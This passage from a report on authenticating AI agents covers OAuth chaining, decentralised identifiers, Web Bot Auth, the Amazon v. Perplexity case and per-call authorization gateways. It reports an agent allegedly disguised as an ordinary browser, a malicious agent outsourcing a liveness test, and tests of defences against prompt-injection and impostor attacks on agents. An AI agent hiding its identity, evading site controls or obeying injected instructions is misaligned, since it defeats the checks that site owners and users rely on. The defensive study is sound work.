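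Identity chaining works only if the two authorization servers already trust each other. If each of 50 buyers trades with each of 40 suppliers, they need 2,000 separate arrangements. The OpenID Foundation recommends a shared scheme instead, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example. Each company enrols with a trust anchor, an organisation that members trust to vouch for the other members. The anchor's signed statements let a supplier find a new buyer's current keys and see what that buyer may issue. The 90 companies would then need 90 enrolments. The anchor takes over deciding whom to admit and what to do when a member's agents misbehave.

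### What the delivery firm can verify

The delivery firm has a contract with the supplier and knows the key of the supplier's authorization server, but it has never heard of the employee or her company.

| Claim | What the delivery firm can establish |
|---|---|
| The supplier approved this booking | Verified, by the signature on the grant |
| The sales agent is calling | Verified only as far as the caller holds the key in the token |
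| The purchasing agent placed the order | Taken on trust from the supplier |
| The employee authorised the purchase | Taken on trust from the supplier, which relied on her company |
| The order was within her spending limit | Taken on trust; the token does not contain the limit |

On the third row, McGuinness states that a server issuing a new token copies the earlier actors into it without necessarily having authenticated them. The key in the token belongs only to the agent making the current call. A dishonest or compromised authorization server at the supplier could therefore invent both the purchasing agent and the employee, and the delivery firm's checks would all pass.

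Whether the employee exists hardly matters for an ordinary delivery, because the supplier pays the delivery firm either way. It matters when the delivery firm is about to act on the customer's authority rather than the supplier's. For example, the sales agent might ask it to redirect a parcel the customer has already paid for, because "the employee has moved offices". The nested names make the request look better supported than it is, so the delivery firm should confirm it with the customer directly.

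The supplier could forward the original grant so that the delivery firm could check the buyer's signature itself, but stronger proof for the last system in the chain tends to mean less privacy for the person at the start. The delivery firm would need to know the buyer's key, and it might learn the employee's name and what her company pays for lamps. Kasselman and colleagues require exchanges between domains to disclose only what the receiving server needs for its decision.

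The OpenID Foundation describes a chain of four hops in which the final service may receive only the identity of the calling agent, "Agent D", and not that of the person at the start of the chain or the agents in between.

### Agents that create further agents

The purchasing agent might start five smaller agents, one for each kind of office supply, and let each spend up to £500. Each limit is below the £2,000 that the employee allowed, but together they come to £2,500. A rule that permission must shrink at each step does not prevent this. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Kalyanasundaram, says that reasoning about and limiting the combined authority of a deep or fast-changing chain is an unsolved problem.

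The company can keep a running total if every new agent has to get its token from the authorization server. South notes that this central route also makes revocation simpler, at the price of a delay for each exchange. The alternative is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anybody. Macaroons, one such format, do this with a chain of codes. The issuer computes the first code from a secret key *k*, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

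*s*₀ = MAC(*k*, token number)
*s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, "at most £500")
*s*₂ = MAC(*s*₁, "lamps only")

MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation that nobody can run backwards. The purchasing agent passes on the restrictions and *s*₂ but not the earlier codes. The new agent can add a restriction but cannot remove one, because it would need *s*₀ or *s*₁ to compute a valid code without that restriction. The receiving system checks the final code by repeating the calculation from *k*. A supplier does not have *k*, so macaroons suit the issuer's own systems. Biscuits, a later format, use public-key signatures, which an outside supplier can check.

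These formats prove that each holder could only narrow what the token allows. But since nobody contacts the issuer, nobody tracks the total, and the five agents could still spend £2,500. South also says that if the employee withdraws her approval, there is no clear way to communicate this down a chain of tokens that agents made offline. He suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, to limit the harm done before the withdrawal takes effect. Somebody would still have to count the uses, and the five suppliers are in different organisations with no shared record of them.

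An ordinary OAuth chain offers weaker proof, because the delivery firm's token contains the final permission and the agents' names but not what each agent was allowed to do earlier. Even a list of the earlier permissions would not prove that each step narrowed them. Jones and colleagues define a scope's meaning as specific to each service, so no general rule can establish that delivery:create is smaller than a £2,000 spending limit. Here it is not really smaller, because the employee never had the right to book vans on the supplier's account. The sales agent combines her order with the supplier's own authority, and somebody at the supplier has to decide that the combination is reasonable. The OpenID Foundation wants every system to log how it narrowed each token. After a dispute, the three firms could compare these logs if they were willing to share them.

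### Work that outlives the session

Suppose the lamps are out of stock for three weeks. The employee logged in for an afternoon, and her agent's access tokens expired within minutes. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a refresh token in this situation so that a program can keep working while the user is absent. They also state that an exchange does not closely link the old token to the new one. So if the employee leaves the company in the second week and an administrator there revokes her tokens, the tokens that the supplier issued may remain valid until they expire, unless the company also notifies the supplier.

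South recommends that an agent with long-running work have a durable identity separate from the employee's session. He admits that this makes the agent a valuable target, because an attacker who takes it over can act in several systems for a long time. The company would have to remove the agent from all of them at once, not just revoke a token. A common shortcut is to issue long-lived tokens. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group found agents in production systems using tokens that lasted four months, while the group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most operations.

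Most of the wait requires no token. Once the supplier has accepted the order, it has a contract and can ship the lamps in three weeks without further authority from the employee. It needs new authority only if something changes. If the original lamp is discontinued and its replacement brings the order to £600, the purchasing agent has to return to the company's authorization server, which can send the employee a request on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues note another gap here, which is that the standard for such requests assumes the agent's program starts them and does not fit well when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task.

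### Systems that accept only a static key

The delivery firm may offer only one API key per customer. A gateway at the supplier can still check the sales agent's identity and record the whole chain, but the delivery firm learns only that the supplier called. The supplier can add the order number as a reference, but the delivery firm cannot verify it. The delivery firm's own records therefore cannot establish which agent was behind the call, and an investigator has to rely on the supplier's log.

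Newer systems have this problem too. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation reported that most language model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access. An agent could identify itself properly to the supplier and still call its own model with a static key.

### Extending OAuth or starting from decentralised identifiers

Every mechanism so far extends OAuth, which South and Kalyanasundaram both favour as the starting point. South worries mainly that every vendor will develop its own identity system, leaving agents needing dozens of identities to operate. Kalyanasundaram, who works at the software company WSO2, would accept a new mechanism only as a last resort. Both concede that the existing standards work best inside one organisation. South finds that they may fall short when agents cross between organisations or work without the user present.

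The rival approach uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which are names that owners create without asking a central provider. Anyone can look up a DID to find its owner's public keys. An issuer can sign a verifiable credential, which is a statement about the DID's holder. The holder keeps the credential and shows it when asked, and the receiving system checks the signature without contacting the issuer.

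Kalyanasundaram partly takes this side, and would use OAuth within a company and verifiable credentials between companies. He reasons that arrangements between pairs of companies do not scale to many short-lived collaborations, and that a login provider involved in every transaction observes them all. South also mentions verifiable credentials as an option where no common provider exists. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to use between organisations, and whether to keep OAuth within them.

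Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, go further. They argue that systems such as OAuth assume central enrolment and lasting identities, while agents may come into existence on demand and move between platforms. They also argue that central services become bottlenecks when very many agents authenticate at once. In their design, the agent's controller registers a DID on the Ethereum blockchain with two pairs of keys. One pair can change the record, and the agent uses the other for daily signing. Issuers then sign credentials about three things:

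- where the agent comes from, including its model, which the issuer tests by looking for a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) in the model's text
- its capabilities, which the issuer tests by calling the agent's tools and running benchmarks
- its compliance with rules such as data protection law

To verify another agent, an agent sends it a fresh random number. The other agent signs the number together with its credentials. The first agent looks up the other's public key on the blockchain, then checks the signature, the number, the credentials' expiry dates and whether it trusts each issuer.

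AgentDID adds two tests of the agent's current state. The agent has to complete a small task within a time limit, such as summarising a text, fetching the date and computing a hash of the text with its tools. It may also have to send a signed hash of the conversation so far, so the other side can check whether both have the same record.

Xu and colleagues tested a prototype on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, with agents that ran on two Qwen models. Between 1 and 50 pairs of agents authenticated at the same time.

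| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking identity | About 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain |
| The small task | About as long, mostly spent waiting for the language model |
| Comparing conversations | Under 1 second |
| Whole procedure | About 13.5 seconds, with little change from 1 pair to 50 |
| Completed procedures per second | 0.07 with 1 pair, 3.25 with 50 pairs |
| Registering one DID, average of 100 | 15.37 seconds and an estimated $0.88 |

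If 50 pairs each take 13.5 seconds and do not slow one another down, they complete about 3.7 procedures a second, which is close to the measured 3.25. The test therefore showed no serious congestion at 50 pairs, but it did not show where congestion begins, and Xu and colleagues ask how to manage millions of agents. They did not run OAuth on the same machine for comparison. A service can verify a signed OAuth token with a stored key, without contacting anyone, which weakens their bottleneck argument. AgentDID spent most of its 6.5 seconds on a lookup that such a service does not need. A DID does not have to be on a blockchain, so this delay is more a weakness of the prototype than of DIDs in general.

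The security proof assumes honest controllers and issuers, and the experiments measured time, cost and storage rather than resistance to attack. The small task shows only that somebody completed it in time, so a malicious agent could pass it to a more capable one and return the answer under its own signature. The comparison of conversations has a similar limit, since a program can store and hash a transcript that its model does not use.

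The receiving agent in AgentDID still keeps a list of trusted issuers, although the paper's title calls the system "trustless". Anybody can create a DID, so a valid signature from an unknown issuer is no more reason for trust than a certificate from an unknown company. OpenID Federation uses trust anchors and Kalyanasundaram uses a shared registry of acceptable issuers, and somebody has to run each of these lists. The credentials that Xu and colleagues describe establish what the purchasing agent is, but they don't cover an employee's spending limit or show that she allowed the agent to spend £540.

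Verifiable credentials could still improve the three-hop example. The employee's company could sign a credential for the order alone, and the delivery firm could check that signature itself instead of relying on the supplier. Some credential formats also let the holder reveal only selected facts, so the purchasing agent could prove that the company approved the delivery address without showing the price. Revocation is the weak point because the delivery firm does not contact the issuer and so has to consult a published list of withdrawn credentials. Kalyanasundaram lists prompt revocation as an open problem. Short expiry times would help, but the agent would then have to return to the issuer often, which loses part of the advantage over OAuth.

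Identity chaining is the better foundation for three firms that already have contracts. It uses servers that many companies already run, it carries the employee's authority as well as the agent's name, and it lets each firm refuse to issue a token under its own rules. A signed credential from the buyer is worth adding where the last firm acts on the buyer's authority, as with the redirected parcel. The case for portable credentials is stronger where the parties have no contract and no common provider, but the choice of trusted issuers then matters more than the format they sign in.

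## Agents from strangers, public websites and the case for anonymity

The lamp buyer, the supplier and the delivery firm had contracts, so they could agree in advance whose signatures to trust. A newspaper or an online shop has no such agreement with most of its visitors. An agent may come from a company the site's owner has never heard of and work for someone with no account there.

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues limited the first project to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. They left out external agents from untrusted sources, though a later round might cover public-facing and individual agents. This is a sensible place to start, but public websites mostly have to deal with the agents that were left out.

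Consumer agents are harder still because they often use the customer's own login. NIST reports that FIDO, which writes login standards, is exploring ways to give agents authenticators bound to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their logins unless the secure method is the easy one. A shop that refuses borrowed logins today may therefore be asking for a credential its customers have no practical way to get.

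### Web Bot Auth

Websites usually recognise automated visitors, such as search engine crawlers, by their network addresses or by the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that anybody can copy the string and that it is often unclear who is using an address rented from a cloud platform. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, uses message signatures instead and requires no earlier contact between the agent and the site.

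Suppose a company called Shopper runs a shopping agent, which wants to read a shop's page about a desk lamp.

1. Shopper generates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a file at a standard location on its own domain.
2. The agent adds a line to its request that names Shopper's domain. It signs at least that line and the shop's domain name, along with the times when the signature starts and expires.
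3. The shop reads the line and, unless it already has the key, fetches it from Shopper's domain over an encrypted connection. It keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The shop finds the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request, then verifies the signature and checks the times.
5. The shop decides whether to send the page, limit the agent's requests or refuse.

With shortened names, the request might look like this:

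```
GET /lamps/desk-17
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="shopper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1791367200; expires=1791367260;
    keyid="fingerprint of Shopper's public key"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:the signature itself:
```

Here "@authority" stands for the shop's domain name, and the signature lasts one minute.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published on Shopper's domain signed those parts of the request. In practice, this tells the shop which operator signed if it already knows who controls the domain. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission to do what it asks. A fraudster can register a domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when sites block the first. The protocol is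 meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

The shop also does not learn which user or which copy of the agent sent the request. If Shopper signs for a million customers with one key, that key is a shared credential. The signature is still useful because the shop can report a bad request to Shopper, which may be able to find the responsible copy in its logs.

Signing is awkward for an agent that runs in a browser on the customer's computer. Shopper cannot safely put its private key in every copy, because any customer could extract it. It could sign on its own server, but it would then normally learn which sites each customer visits. It could also give each installation its own key, but sites could then use the key's fingerprint like a serial number to track one household across the web. Meunier and Major advise operators to avoid long-lived unique identifiers for this reason.

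The sample signature includes the shop's domain name but not the page or the action, so anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same shop until the minute is up. An agent may also sign the action, the page and a digest of the body, but the protocol does not require this, and it recommends only that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a thief steals Shopper's private key, Shopper can remove the public key from its domain but cannot notify the sites that have a copy. Meunier and Major's sample file lets sites keep their copy for a day, so they could go on accepting the thief's signatures for that long.

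Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote on an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague feared the method might be too weak for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection so that a thief could not reuse it elsewhere. Like mutual TLS, this would not work through a proxy that ends the connection.

The protocol is not yet a standard. An IETF working group published its first version on 1 September 2026, according to the history page for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The guide *web-bot-auth*, from a personal blog, gives 30 April as the group's deadline for submitting its specifications for approval, so the work is at least four months late. According to the same guide, Cloudflare verifies these signatures in its firewall and bot-management services, recommends that they expire after about a minute, and does not check for reused one-time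 numbers.

Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card where an operator can state an agent's purpose and expected rate of requests, and the blog lists an Amazon engineer among its authors. Large companies are interested in the protocol, but Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature.

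### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can log in to a customer's Amazon account, search for products and place orders. Amazon claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* repeats the claim). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

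In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Amazon complained, among other things, that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

Perplexity defended its users' right to choose whatever AI they want. It also accused Amazon of suing because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, The Indian Express reported in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In its appeal, Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon may well have had both a commercial motive and a genuine worry about security.

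On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court found that the assistant probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The appeals court suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). It overturned the order on 4 August.

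In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) explains that the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers through her own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using an agent. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before them, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

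Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then amended its complaint. It accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and blocked Muse, an AI product made by Meta, from its store, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). New facts about how Perplexity's assistant works could change the outcome. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments beneath McCarthy's post that the August decision invites courts to examine what a provider does to help its users. The court did not define the point at which the provider, rather than the user, becomes the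 one who acts.

At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet decided the case.

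Amazon already knows which customer's account is in use, but it also wants to know whether the customer or her software is acting. Knowing this would help Amazon settle a dispute over an order or block a faulty release of the assistant, but it would also let Amazon shut out a competitor. Perplexity had little reason to identify its agent to a shop that had already refused to allow it. If shops block every agent that identifies itself, only agents that hide will keep working there, so a shop that wants honest identification has to offer some access in return.

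The August ruling makes one law less useful against the company that supplies the agents, at least on the facts the court considered, but it does not oblige Amazon to serve them. A site that can recognise an agent can still refuse it by technical means.

### What anonymity protects

People read public web pages without giving a name, and their browsers do not sign requests. Meunier and Major stress that a site cannot tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, a program or somebody trying to evade a block. A newspaper that refused every unsigned request would turn away almost all its human readers. To refuse only unsigned agents, it would need another way to tell them from people, such as making every reader log in or pass a test, which would burden even people who don't use agents.

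Some reading is also sensitive. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity. Both had used the browser to research medical conditions, and one had also researched child custody proceedings, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the address of every page they visited after they had turned this tracking off. The data allegedly included identifiers that could link a person's browsing over time, according to International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. No court had ruled on these claims by the end of November. An agent's operator is well placed to watch its users, and hiding the agent's identity from websites doesn't prevent that.

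A signature makes someone easier to track when fewer people use the same key. If a clinic and a law firm compare logs and both find visits from Shopper, they learn little, because a million people use Shopper's key. But a woman who runs her own agent on her own domain may be the only person using her key, so the two sites could match her visits. A rule that every agent must sign would therefore leave the customers of large operators with the most privacy, and would give people a reason to rent an agent from one of them.

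Journalists and researchers object for a different reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in the Amazon case that journalists and researchers study online platforms with scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools, which often rely on accounts that users voluntarily share. A platform that could identify all these tools could block the ones that investigate it. But the brief is about what anti-hacking laws forbid. Someone can agree that such research should not be a crime and still think a platform may refuse to serve an unidentified tool, especially one using somebody's account.

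The objection about gatekeepers applies less to Web Bot Auth itself than to how companies use it. Anybody with a domain can publish a key without asking permission, which is much cheaper than buying a block of network addresses. But a signature does little to get a new operator admitted if a few large shops, or a network company that checks visitors for thousands of sites, accept only operators on their own lists. Goldman accepts that website owners need the power to keep out hostile traffic but expects them to claim more power than they need. In the Amazon case, the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, supported Amazon, while Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group, supported Perplexity.

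### Proving membership without a name

A site may only need to know that an agent belongs to a group whose members somebody has checked. Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of Web Bot Auth's scope, but cryptography offers several ways to provide it. One is a blind signature, where an issuer signs a token without seeing it.

Suppose an association has checked 10,000 people who use agents and gives each member 100 tokens a day. The association publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, modulo *n*. The agent picks a random token number *t* and a random blinding number *r*. It computes *H*(*t*), a hash of the token number, and sends the association the blinded value *b*. The association returns *c*, and the agent divides by *r* to get the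 signature *s*:

*b* = *H*(*t*) · *r*ᵉ mod *n*
*c* = *b*ᵈ = *H*(*t*)ᵈ · *r* mod *n*
*s* = *c* / *r* = *H*(*t*)ᵈ mod *n*

The agent later shows *t* and *s* to a website. The site checks that *s*ᵉ equals *H*(*t*) and that nobody has used the token before. The association saw only *b*, which the random *r* disguised, so it cannot recognise the token even if the site sends it a copy.

This privacy makes it hard to deal with abuse. If an agent uses a token to post a libel, the site knows only that one of the 10,000 members supplied it. The association can't identify the member either, so it will issue that member another 100 tokens the next day. Even if it finds the culprit by other means, it can't cancel that member's remaining tokens. It could change its signing key, but this would cancel everyone else's tokens too, as revoking the group key did for the forty accounting agents. Tokens that expire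 at midnight limit the damage, but a member can still sell them or give them to other agents before then.

A pseudonym for each site is often a better compromise. The agent computes it from the site's name and a secret in its credential, then proves that it did so correctly without revealing the secret. It has the same pseudonym on every visit to that site and unrelated ones at other sites. The site can block an abusive pseudonym, and the agent cannot get a new one there as long as the association gives each member only one credential. The site still cannot identify the credential's holder in order to sue them. Some schemes let a chosen authority reveal the holder after serious abuse, but the holder's anonymity then depends on that authority.

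| Credential | What the site learns | Can the site stop one abuser? | Can two sites match a member's visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, one key for all customers | Which operator signed | Only with the operator's help | Not from the key |
| One-use blind token | That a member supplied it | No | Not from the token |
| Pseudonym for each site | That the same member has returned | Yes, on that site | Not from the pseudonym |
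| Pseudonym that an authority can open | The same, and the member's name if the authority reveals it | Yes | Only with the authority's help |

The last column is accurate only if nothing else identifies the visitor. A token issued and used at 10:02 may be easy to trace if few members were active then, and a network address or an unusual series of pages can also reveal who the visitor is. Somebody also has to decide who may join the association. Blind signatures limit what this gatekeeper learns about its members, but the gatekeeper can still exclude people.

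### Reading, commenting and paying

A site can refuse unidentified agents, admit them with limits or admit them freely. The likely results of each choice depend on the agent's purpose.

| Request | Refuse | Admit with limits | Admit freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | Burdens human readers and blocks some legitimate research | Keeps the page open and slows heavy users | Works until agents overload the site |
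| Post a comment | Reduces spam but silences people with good reason to hide their names | Allows anonymous speech in small amounts | Lets one operator flood the discussion |
| Make a payment | Blocks purchases that nobody could answer for | Suits small prepaid purchases | Leaves the shop or a cardholder with losses that may be impossible to trace |

Rate limits are the best policy for reading public pages. A site could allow each network address one page a second and give signed agents a higher limit if they behave well. This would not stop somebody with a thousand addresses, and a total cap on unsigned requests would slow down human readers too. But because the pages are public, the main harm is the load on the server, which the site can measure and control without identifying readers.

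Comments need tighter limits because other people read them. A site might accept three comments a day from each pseudonym and have a moderator check the first few. A moderator can usually delete a bad comment, but a libel may already have done its damage. A site that cannot afford moderators has a better case for requiring named accounts.

A shop should normally refuse a payment from an unidentified agent, because somebody may later deny authorising it. A 20p payment for an article with a prepaid token is a reasonable exception, since the publisher already has the money and no one else's card is at risk. For a larger order, the shop needs to know who the customer and the agent are, and how much the customer has allowed the agent to spend.

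This refusal won't stop an agent that uses the customer's own login. The shop should give customers an easy way to grant an agent its own limited access before it forbids borrowed logins. In the meantime, it can ask the customer to confirm any order above £50 on her phone. If the agent can't use the phone, this protects her even when the shop doesn't know that an agent placed the order.

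## What enforcement costs

Giving an agent its own credential takes work from the people who build and run it and from every service it calls. Most organisations have yet to do much of this work. By contrast, a shop can ask a customer to confirm an order on her phone without changing anything in her agent.

### How many agents use static or shared keys

Many agents reach other services through MCP servers, and the instructions for these servers show which credentials their developers expect. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected the instructions for 5,205 open-source projects and had a language model sort them by credential type. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model could not classify. About 86% of the servers with a known type therefore used static credentials.

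The study is less reliable than its size suggests. About 30% of the projects turned out not to be real servers, and Skverer admits that the model struggled with several of the questions. The sample is from 2025 and favours popular projects. The study also can't show whether agents share keys, because nobody can tell from the instructions how many programs will use the same key. But a developer who follows the instructions will usually end up with a long-lived key. Often there is no alternative, because, as Trail of Bits points out in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), not every service that people want to connect supports OAuth.

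Postman, which makes software for building and managing APIs, surveyed 8,953 developers, architects and executives in 2026. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, 30.1% let agents use the same credentials as ordinary API clients, and 39.7% had not started work on credentials and identity for agents. About a third had already given every agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026). Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, found that 17% had done so. Both surveys count organisations, so a company with one agent counts as much as a company with a thousand.

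Companies that design an API before the software around it are better organised in most respects, yet Help Net Security reports that Postman found 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of other companies. The explanation offered is that they run more agents. However, ITmedia gives 43.2% as the share of such companies with agents in production, so one of the outlets may have mixed up the figures.

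GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new keys and passwords published by mistake in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. Only 1.2 million of them, about 4%, were for AI services, and some of those probably belonged to ordinary scripts rather than agents. The figure most directly related to agents is the 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files.

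All of these companies sell products for the problems they measured. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells short-lived credentials for agents, Gravitee sells a platform for managing agents, and GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys. Since September 2026 Postman has offered Passport, which keeps real keys away from agents, according to ITmedia's *「APIキーを守る」ではなく「AIエージェントに渡さない」*. The companies gain if readers are alarmed, and their percentages are less precise than the decimal places imply. Still, Postman's figures suggest that if services refused shared credentials tomorrow, agents would stop working at about three in ten organisations. The survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggests it would be nearer to half.

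### Token lifetimes and revocation signals

Replacing static keys with short-lived tokens creates a steady load on the authorization server. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each needs a valid token for each of 8 services all day. The server then has to keep 80,000 tokens fresh, so the number of new tokens per second is 80,000 divided by the lifetime in seconds. (These figures, like the others in this section without a named source, are illustrative.)

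| Token lifetime | New tokens a second | New tokens a day | Longest use of a stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 267 | 23 million | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 22 | 1.9 million | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 0.9 | 80,000 | 1 day |

The last column applies when the thief cannot renew the token. If the thief copies it at a random moment, half its lifetime remains on average.

The average request rate understates the peak load. If all 10,000 agents start at nine o'clock, their five-minute tokens expire together, and 80,000 requests reach the server at once every five minutes. A random delay before each renewal spreads the requests out. Agents can also fetch each token only when they need it, which reduces the total number of requests but slows the first call to each service.

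A revocation signal is a message in which the issuer tells a service to stop accepting a credential before it expires. With these signals, the company could use one-hour tokens and still stop a known thief within seconds. If it revokes 20 credentials a day and notifies 8 services each time, it sends 160 messages a day, whereas cutting the token lifetime from an hour to five minutes would mean issuing 21 million extra tokens a day.

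A signal can end a thief's access only after somebody notices the theft. If a one-hour token is stolen and the company notices after ten minutes, a signal can end the access up to 50 minutes early. If the company notices after two hours, the token has already expired. Salesloft detected the Drift intrusion twelve days after the earliest known misuse, and no signal could have gone out before then. Short token lifetimes limit a theft even if nobody has noticed it.

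Deciding to revoke also takes time. In Gravitee's survey, only 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. At the others, a stolen one-hour token would normally expire before anyone sent a signal about it. Signals may also get lost, and a service in another organisation may never have subscribed to them, so tokens still need an expiry time.

The company can set different token lifetimes for different services. If one of the eight services makes payments and uses five-minute tokens, while the other seven use one-hour tokens and signals, the server issues about 53 tokens a second instead of 267. This seems better for most companies, because the shortest lifetimes then apply where someone with a stolen token could do the most harm in a few minutes.

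### The delay from checking every call

Suppose a request passes through four systems. At each hop, checking the credential takes 0.2 ms, and getting a new token takes 40 ms. The average total delay depends mostly on how many tokens the callers already have in memory:

90% in memory: 4 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 40) = 16.8 ms
None in memory: 4 × (0.2 + 40) = 160.8 ms

In about 66% of cases (0.9⁴), all four tokens are in memory and the checks take 0.8 ms. In the rest, at least one token is missing and the request takes 41 ms or more, so hardly any request takes 17 ms. Narrow permissions make missing tokens more common, because a token for one order of twelve lamps can't be used for the next order. A chain that uses new tokens for each transaction will therefore take close to 161 ms every time.

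Two recent systems provide measurements to compare with these assumptions. Both check each call separately, so they can refuse one call from an agent and accept the next.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives every agent, tool and data source its own key. The caller signs each call together with its arguments and the name of the policy that governs it. A checkpoint in front of the tool verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and applies the policy. Combining policies can only narrow what is allowed, so an action must satisfy the rules for both the caller and the tool.

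Tests of the system used 174 cases based on 11 kinds of attack, including credential theft and the confused deputy. They also re-created two published attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on GitHub's MCP server. The system blocked every attack and raised no false alarms. Signing took about 0.10 ms and verifying 0.09 ms on an eight-core computer. The whole check stayed under 1 ms for a local tool, but having a language model also judge the request added 150 to 500 ms.

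The speed is believable, since these are ordinary signatures. The perfect score is less convincing, partly because Rajagopalan works for a security company, MACAW Security, and the system's designers also designed the tests. The re-created Atlas attack failed because a policy denied access to files that hold credentials, so an organisation gets the same protection only if someone has written such a policy. Since the cases centre on attacks, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how often the system would obstruct ordinary work.

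*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the check in a gateway on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change the rules. The user signs each message to the agent, and each tool call must refer to the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether this user may use this tool with these arguments. Someone in a shared channel can claim to be the owner, but without the owner's key, their message gives the agent no extra authority.

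Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios against 15 language models, five times each, and counted a model as failing a scenario if it tried the dangerous action even once. The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that the setup guaranteed this result, because the gateway treated every caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners.

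A smaller comparison comes closer to measuring what identity adds. Kodathala replayed nine cases from an earlier study of agents, using the full system and two reduced versions. The full system blocked all nine. The version that checked only the arguments blocked four and missed the five in which an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do. The version with only delegation tokens blocked none. The two reduced versions were simplified copies of other people's designs. The identity that mattered was the user's, not the agent's, so the result supports checking whose authority an agent acts on more than it supports giving agents separate names.

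The gateway took at most 0.03 ms to decide, not counting the time to reach the machine it runs on, and Kodathala gives no end-to-end delay. For another system, which looks up its policy in a cloud registry, Kodathala cites a median of 53 ms. This makes 40 ms a plausible allowance for getting a token over a network and confirms that the network adds far more delay than the cryptography. At Rajagopalan and Rao's speed, signing 267 tokens a second would occupy about 3% of one processor core.

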